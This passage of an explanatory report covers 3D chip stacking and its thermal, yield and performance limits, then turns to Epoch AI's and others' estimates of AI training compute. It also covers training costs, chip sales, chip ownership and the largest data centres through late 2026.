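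AMD's MI300A stacks its processors, while Nvidia's GH200 places its processor and GPU side by side, so comparing them gives a rough indication of what stacking adds. *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) tested both on a quantum-mechanical simulation of materials. Each ran 2.0 to 2.8 times as fast as a server with ordinary processors. The GH200 slowed down in one part of the work when the data outgrew the GPU's own memory, and the MI300A lost time reserving memory and starting tasks. The chips differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of stacking, but the results suggest that a design without stacked processors can be about as fast.

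### Layers built on one wafer

Monolithic 3D means building a second layer of transistors directly on top of a finished first layer instead of bonding two chips together. The layers line up almost perfectly, so the vertical wires can be as dense as those within a chip. The difficulty is that making ordinary silicon transistors takes temperatures of around 1,000°C, which would ruin the metal wiring in the layer below.

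Flash memory chips have used many layers of storage cells for over a decade. Those cells are identical and slow, and only a few are active at a time. Adding layers of fast logic is much harder.

In December 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a chip with layers of memory and logic, made at SkyWater, a commercial American factory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes the process. The bottom layer has silicon transistors. The layers above it contain memory cells, which store data as electrical resistance, and carbon nanotube transistors. Both can be made at 415°C or below. The circuits that read the memory fit underneath the cells, leaving space for more connections.

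The design achieved four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flatter version with the same area and delay. Both versions use similar memory and the same generation of manufacturing, so the comparison is a fair test of the layout, but it does not show how the design compares with current AI chips. SkyWater used 90- and 130-nanometre processes, which were leading-edge in the early 2000s and fit far fewer transistors into a given area than today's processes.

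Larger figures for this technology come from simulations and projections, not tests of the chip. In simulations, taller stacks ran AI tasks up to 12 times as fast, according to a summary by AllMind. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First truly 3D chip fabbed at US foundry* mentions a possible 1,000-fold improvement in energy-delay product, the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. A chip that used a thirtieth of the energy and took a thirtieth of the time would come close. The team has projected such a gain for future chips but has not yet built one that achieves it.

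A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), still a research device, applies the same idea to individual transistors. Chip circuits use two types of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. They normally sit side by side, but a CFET stacks one on the other. At best this halves the area, about the same gain as one generation of shrinking under Dennard's rules. CFETs are at the finest end of Beyne's chart of 3D technologies, with connections only tens of nanometres apart.

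### Heat between the layers

A chip's heat leaves mostly through its top surface. Stacking two identical chips doubles the heat under that surface, and the lower chip's heat has to pass through the upper one. Layers of insulation and bonding material slow the heat further. Stacking therefore works best when one layer runs cool. HBM's memory chips use little power compared with a GPU. V-Cache has plain pieces of silicon over the processor cores to carry their heat past the added memory.

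Putting HBM on top of a GPU would further shorten the wires between them. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes imec's simulation of how hot this design would get. Imec modelled four stacks of twelve memory chips each on one GPU, with a cooler above the memory and power use typical of AI training. The simulated GPU reached 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory sat beside it under the same cooling. Such heat would stop both parts from working. It also increases leakage in the GPU and makes DRAM cells lose their charge faster.

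Several changes together lowered the simulated peak temperature to 70.8°C. They included removing the control chip at the bottom of each stack, merging memory stacks, improving the heat-conducting silicon, cooling from both sides and running the GPU more slowly. Halving the GPU's clock speed alone lowered the temperature from 120°C to below 100°C, the target for the memory, and slowed training by 28 percent. Training would have taken twice as long if clock speed had been the only limit, so much of each step was probably spent waiting for data.

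According to imec, the stacked package would still outperform the flat one in work done per unit of area. A GPU that is 28 percent slower does roughly three-quarters as much work, so the stacked design is better on this measure if it takes up less than three-quarters of the area. Area would matter much less to an owner who is short of electricity or money for GPUs. Nobody has yet published tests of a large GPU built this way, so these results depend on imec's assumptions about power and cooling.

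Nvidia has described a similar future design, with memory on top of GPU tiles and optical links between packages. TechPowerUp reports that current technology can't cool it adequately and that Nvidia would need more than a million optical connections a month to make it commercially viable. Beyne proposes standing memory stacks on their edges underneath the processor, with liquid cooling between them. This design, still only a concept, would leave the top of the processor free for its own cooler. Today's packages are nearly flat, about 40 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre high.

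### Yield and cost

Yield is the share of manufactured parts that work. If each layer is added successfully with probability y and one failure ruins the stack, a stack of n layers works with probability y^n.

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 54.0% | 44.0% |

To get 90 percent of 16-layer stacks to work, a manufacturer needs a yield of 99.34 percent per layer. Individual connections must be even more reliable. At AMD's spacing, a 100-square-millimetre chip fully covered with hybrid bonds has about 1.2 million of them. For 99 percent of these chips to work without spare bonds, fewer than one bond in 100 million can fail.

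Testing chips before assembly avoids much of this multiplication. Suppose 80 percent of the chips on each wafer work. Bonding two whole wafers together produces good pairs only 64 percent of the time, because a good chip may land on a bad one. If the manufacturer cuts up one wafer and places only chips that passed testing onto working chips on the other wafer, most remaining failures come from bonding. But cutting creates dust, which can spoil a hybrid bond, and placing chips one at a time is slower and less precise. Imec's finest connection spacing is 0.2 µm for whole wafers and 2 µm for separate chips, so separate chips can have only a hundredth as many connections per unit area.

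Stacking can also improve yield by replacing one large chip with several small ones. If random defects average 0.1 per square centimetre, a chip of 800 square millimetres has a 45 percent chance (e^(−0.8)) of having none. A chip of 200 square millimetres has an 82 percent chance, and discarding a defective one wastes a quarter as much silicon. The MI300A's designers also included spare computing units. Each of its graphics chips has 40, of which only 38 need to work.

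A failure late in assembly is expensive. An MI300A that fails after final bonding can waste nine processor chips, four base chips and eight memory stacks. Larger interposers also cost more because fewer fit on a wafer. Beyne estimates that a second row of HBM beside the processor would enlarge the interposer by over 50 percent, and the longer wires to the outer row would reduce its bandwidth. HBM has also been in short supply since 2025.

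### Stacking's share of recent growth

Most of the growth in computing speed happened before any of these products existed. The fastest machine's speed grew by 14.6 orders of magnitude from ENIAC to LineShine, 12.8 of them before the second half of 2013. HBM reached the market in 2015, V-Cache in 2022 and the MI300A in 2023, all while the TOP500's leading machine was improving more slowly than before.

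For AI machines, stacking can explain only part of the growth in performance per chip, which was 1.6× a year in Pilz and colleagues' data. The MI300X shows how a single generation's gain breaks down. Its 16-bit peak is 3.4 times that of the MI250X:

1.38 (more computing units) × 1.24 (faster clock) × 2.0 (more work per unit on each tick) ≈ 3.4

Stacking contributed most directly to the factor of 1.38, by making room in the package. That factor accounts for about a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The doubling came from redesigned matrix units. This split is rough because the MI300X also moved to a smaller manufacturing process, and because putting cache on the lower chips freed space for bigger matrix units. For the MI300A, which gives part of its space to ordinary processor cores, the factor of 1.38 falls to 1.04. El Capitan, which uses the MI300A, has an HPL speed per core only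 7 percent higher than Frontier's.

HBM matters more than this breakdown suggests, because peak speed does not measure memory performance. An MI300X with twelve channels of the fastest ordinary memory instead of HBM would have about 0.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth, a sixth of its actual figure, and would generate text for a single user at a sixth of the speed. Training would slow down less, because the chip would need matrices with about 4,400 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy, and large language models have bigger ones. Other steps in training would still slow down. Stacking has therefore contributed a modest part of the growth in peak FLOP/s and a much larger part of the growth in inference speed.

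Stacking is unlikely to replace transistor shrinking, despite the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that three-dimensional computing would take over from flat chips. A smaller transistor uses less energy each time it switches. A second layer of the same transistors adds capacity but uses just as much energy per switch, so if the total heat can't rise, every layer has to run more slowly. In Intel's processors, power rises with performance^1.73. If the same relationship held for stacked chips, n layers would do n^0.42 times as much work as one layer with the same total power. Two layers would do 34 percent more work and four layers 80 percent more, using two and four times as much silicon.

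Shorter wires save power on top of that, but the savings are limited. If memory and data movement take 60 percent of a computer's power and stacking cuts that part to a third, total power falls to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 of what it was. The computer becomes 1.7 times as efficient, which is less than two years of progress at the recent rate for AI supercomputers. Further gains of this kind would need even shorter wires or more memory close to the processor.

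Pal, Mallik and Gupta (2025), in *System-Technology Co-Optimization for Advanced Integration*, expect packaging to drive the growth of computing systems over the next decade, with power delivery, cooling and cost considered in every design. They may be right about memory bandwidth, where HBM4 has already doubled the number of wires. For arithmetic, Beyne's slides show a role for both packaging and transistor scaling. They show transistor density still rising with each generation, but no longer fast enough to meet demand on its own.

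## Databases of AI training runs

The total computation used in a training run depends on how fast the chips are, how many the developer uses, and how long they run. Developers rarely publish this total, so most published figures are outside estimates. Many of these come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models.

### How to estimate a training run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, the 6ND rule gives the compute directly, which for GPT-3 is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, this method is preferred because the alternative usually requires guessing how busy the chips were.

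The alternative starts from the hardware. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training data, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that it trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 teraflops. If the chips achieved a third of that for 95 days of 86,400 seconds, the total is

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.33 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

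Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, which would put GPT-4's training compute between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. This range depends on leaked information, and an error there is a larger risk than the uncertainty about speed.

When neither method works, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each benchmark, its analysts fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute they know. They then use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. To test the method, they applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. Epoch AI reports that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

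Different methods can give very different estimates, as they did for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The estimate based on its test scores was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimated the hardware used, partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. It arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the estimate from test scores. The hardware estimate is probably more accurate, since a model can score poorly for its size.

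Epoch AI labels each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It expects a confident estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a likely one within a factor of 10 and a speculative one within a factor of 31, each with 90 percent probability. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than Grok 4's, a range that seems too wide if the leak is even roughly right. Errors for single models matter less for long-run trends, because compute has grown by many powers of ten and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, though an error that affected all recent models in the same direction would not.

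### From a 3.4-month doubling time to 4–5× a year

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the first widely known estimate of the trend, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. The total increase was about 300,000-fold, from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

Ending the data with AlphaGo Zero made growth look unusually fast, because few other models used nearly as much compute for years afterward. The pace did not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled ten times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 15 times the estimate above.

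*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 report by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, divided a longer record into three periods. For this report, they first built what is now Epoch AI's database. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From the early 2010s, as researchers moved to neural networks with many layers, it doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015, companies began to train a separate group of much larger models, whose compute doubled about every 10 months.

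By 2024 the database had three times as many compute estimates, and Epoch AI no longer treated the largest models as a separate group with a slower trend. It summarised growth since 2010 as 4 to 5× a year. This range covers several different results, which depend on the models and dates chosen. "Notable" models set a record on a recognised test, attracted over 1,000 citations, had many users or mattered historically. "Top 10" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

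| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable | 2010 – June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7–3.8× |
| Top 10 | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top 10 | 2010 – June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0× |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 – May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Top 10, with them | 2018 – May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
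| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started with less of it. They caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020, and their growth then slowed to the general rate.

Growth in the training compute of the largest models also slowed around 2018. One possible reason is that early experiments used far less hardware than laboratories could already afford, so researchers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but has little confidence in it, and the estimated date of the slowdown depends on which models are included.

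### The largest runs up to late 2026

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of top language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6×. The estimate covers models that ranked among the five largest when they were released, and the fitted trend shows about a 10,000-fold increase in their compute. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of Epoch AI's data, puts growth for notable models of all kinds at 4.3× a year since 2010.

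OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has replaced Grok 4 as the model with the highest estimated training compute. It used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 1.9 times as much as Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 and came out 14 months earlier. At a growth rate of 5× a year, the increase over those 14 months would have been 6.5-fold.

The compute of the largest known training run has grown 45-fold since GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 3× a year. Since GPT-3 in 2020, it has grown 3.6× a year. Each rate compares only two models, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so the fitted trend of 5× a year better summarizes the whole period. Still, unless the database is missing a larger run, the compute of the largest run has recently grown more slowly than that trend.

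The growth rate calculated for the GPT series depends heavily on the starting point. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1, which implies that training compute rose about 50 million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra. It rose 17,000-fold in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but only a further 3,100-fold in the next six years.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

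OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although the exact figures are uncertain. A 100-fold increase over GPT-4 would have taken more than 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason step by step then made extra post-training much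 more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods allowed a tenfold cut in pretraining with no loss of performance. In its example, a model with $20 million spent on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match one with $200 million spent on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long. The methods needed many experiments, which are slower on large models, and a lot of specially prepared training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI had reason to hurry.

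A shortage of chips may also have mattered. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments, and it had no single site large enough. One of its engineers says in an interview, quoted in Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, that it had already trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

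Lockwood is more pessimistic and regards GPT-4.5 as evidence that making models larger was no longer worthwhile. It cost users 10 to 15 times as much per token as the earlier GPT-4o, and many found it disappointing. But OpenAI evidently still expected larger runs to be worthwhile, because it then trained GPT-6 Astra with more compute than even the high estimate for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted a year before.

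The hundredfold steps have not returned, however. Two of them would have made GPT-6 10,000 times as large as GPT-4, but it is about 45 times as large. You points out that a hundredfold step every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he considers unrealistic. Limited chip supply is therefore a good explanation for why the pattern ended, while cheaper gains from post-training better explain why GPT-5 was smaller than its predecessor.

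### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

For models that were among the ten largest when released, Epoch AI measured how fast the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip grew from 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
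| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For the number of chips, the share is ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41), or about 40 percent. The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, compared with 4.2× for training compute, because many records lack one or more of the figures. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year.

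Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, may have added about 1.1× a year. Epoch AI left it out because it had the figure for only 22 models. Each factor's share of the growth also changes somewhat with the sample. If the sample is the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth. If the series starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×.

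Part of the gain in chip speed comes from shorter number formats. The database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so switching to a shorter format counts as a gain in speed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits shorter formats with cutting the power needed for a given amount of training compute eightfold over ten years. Improved hardware efficiency cut it by another factor of 12.

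Longer training runs have contributed a lot, but of the three factors they have the least room to keep growing. Run length for the largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile.

### The cost of a run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1×. The estimates counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Buying its hardware would have cost about $800 million, but the owner could use the machines for other work afterwards.

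As a check, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the runs using cloud rental prices for the chips. These estimates were about twice as high, because most large developers own their chips or negotiate lower prices, but they grew at a similar rate of 2.6× a year. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the cost of any single model, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four even for runs on GPUs.

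AI chips made up 44 percent of the hardware and energy cost on average, and the rest of the servers made up 29 percent. The study also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of that total, and energy accounted for 2 to 6 percent.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5× a year. If compute grew 5× a year over the same period, each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, which is close to the rate at which AI chips improve. Higher spending therefore accounts for most of the recent growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train.

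### What the databases miss

About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

A training run with no published compute figure was not necessarily large. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the models included some that had advanced the state of the art, and the totals included reinforcement learning. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training compute, wrote that he had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26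 FLOP and now thought they had needed half as much hardware. He also noted that McCandlish had said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure weakens the case for treating the largest runs as the best models. Epoch AI noticed the same problem in 2025, when most leading models had used less than three times GPT-4's compute even though the largest runs had grown much more. A trend in the largest runs therefore measures how much compute developers are willing to put into one model, but the best model of the year may have used much less.

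Developers also have unreleased models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes a curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. Loss can't be used in place of a FLOP count, because both better methods and more compute lower it, and it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

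The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to estimate. The model generates many attempts at each task, and a 6ND estimate based on the pretraining data leaves out the compute this takes. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the original model. Estimates from test scores don't help, because reasoning models also raise their scores by using more compute when they answer. The growing use of reinforcement learning also makes it harder to justify excluding the AlphaGo programs from the trend, since they too used most of their compute to generate practice data.

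If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, analysts must also decide whether to count the large model's training compute in the smaller one's total. Epoch AI raises this question but does not answer it.

Experiments are probably the largest omission. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. The ratio at OpenAI was probably higher by 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training. GPT-4.5's final run cost at most about $1.2 billion, using the highest estimates of chip count, duration and hourly price. The other models OpenAI released around that time cost much less to train, so most of the $5 billion must have gone to experiments and unreleased models.

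OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion running finished models in 2024, not counting what Microsoft spent to run them in its own products. Training databases leave out this computing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million if H100s rented for $2 an hour and achieved 40 percent of their peak speed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, about 70 times as much, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

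## Counts of AI chips, clusters and data centres

Training runs use only part of the computing power that AI companies buy, so researchers also count the hardware. Some list known clusters. Others estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold, or use satellite photographs to estimate the size of data centres.

### A list of 500 AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, mostly from company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs and records of AI models. A machine qualified if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training and started up with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. To measure growth, they fitted trend lines to the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten for 16-bit performance when they first ran.

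| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power needed | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

Performance per chip in the largest machines rose faster than the 1.38× a year typical of AI chips at 16-bit precision, because the owners of these machines buy the newest chips. Better chips also account for almost all of the gain in energy efficiency, because cooling and power conversion already wasted little electricity in 2019.

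The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraflops, for a total of 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, was 58 times as fast, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues correctly write that Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance, but a footnote in their paper lists Summit at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high.

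Even a 58-fold increase in six years is 1.9× a year, well below the fitted trend of 2.5×. That trend follows the whole top ten, and Summit was far above the trend line, as were several other machines from 2017 and 2018, for which the data are too patchy to include. A trend that started with these machines would probably be slower.

The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Totals for single companies are therefore unreliable, and adding one machine can noticeably change a country's share. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the listed performance and China had 15 percent. China's share had seemed to reach 40 percent in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether it really had.

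The shift toward company ownership is too large for gaps in the data to explain. Companies owned about 40 percent of the listed performance in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for the leading public ones. Since companies publish less about their machines, their true share is probably higher.

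### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many AI chips it sells, but it reports its revenue. Epoch AI estimates sales by splitting that revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and dividing each model's share by an estimated price. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $102.3 billion. If three-quarters of that came from H100s and the similar H200s at an average of $28,000, the company sold about 2.7 million of them.

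Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, possibly because it assigned too much revenue to the older chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total in H100 equivalents was about 7 percent below Huang's.

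Estimates for other manufacturers are weaker. Epoch AI starts its estimate for Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of what each chip costs to make. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei, and it has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two.

In January 2026, Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sales reached about 16 million by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December. The chips in the January total would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and servers and cooling would roughly double that.

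Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, with Nvidia supplying over 60 percent of it. It estimates that the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The stock grew faster than recent sales because it was tiny before the 2023 surge, so each quarter's sales enlarged it greatly. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth eventually settles at the same rate. This seems to be happening, since the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5× a year from about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, the stock reached nearly 40 million by September 2026.

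These totals count all chips delivered, including those not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips. This has little effect while most of the stock is under two years old, but it will matter more if sales slow.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

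Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates each buyer's share of Nvidia's sales from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own investment figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use separately from ownership, counting research, training and inference together.

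| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's total from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so the same capacity filled with these chips would equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture of chips, so its total falls between the two. As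 a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the hourly price of a chip and got 1.64 million.

The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. The 1.4-gigawatt estimate comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main uncertainty is how much of their parent companies' hardware they get.

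Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation took the longer time, their share would be about half. The rest of the computing power went to smaller developers, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online.

### The largest sites

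Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site in its data grew 3.3× a year between August 2024 and May 2026, doubling every seven months. The last row below comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a later entry on that site.

| Date of record | Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
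| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |

The rate is uncertain because it is based on ten records, all estimates. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, 90 percent of the resulting rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. Epoch AI may also have missed a large site, most likely one outside the United States.

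Colossus 2, in Memphis, cost about $36 billion and has 946 megawatts of IT power, the power available to servers and networks. Its owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get electricity quickly. The chip count is unusually well documented because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had to describe the site when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing lists 110,000 GB200 chips, 110,000 of the newer GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next phase. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these 440,000 chips amount to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Other recent estimates put the site at about 1.5 million.

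### Measuring a data centre from above

Most owners disclose much less, but they cannot easily hide their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site needs enough cooling for its full load. Analysts identify the type of each cooling unit in a satellite image, measure and count the units, and add up the heat they can remove. This gives the site's IT power, which analysts divide by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips.

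At Colossus 2, a September 2025 image showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later gave the first cluster's power as about 210 megawatts. Analysts also use building permits and company statements, which usually give the power of the whole facility. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, puts this at about 1.3 times the IT power. For the largest sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the actual figure four times out of five, and its dates to be within three months.

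Chinese data centres are harder to size because fewer documents are available to check estimates against. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold many AI chips. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

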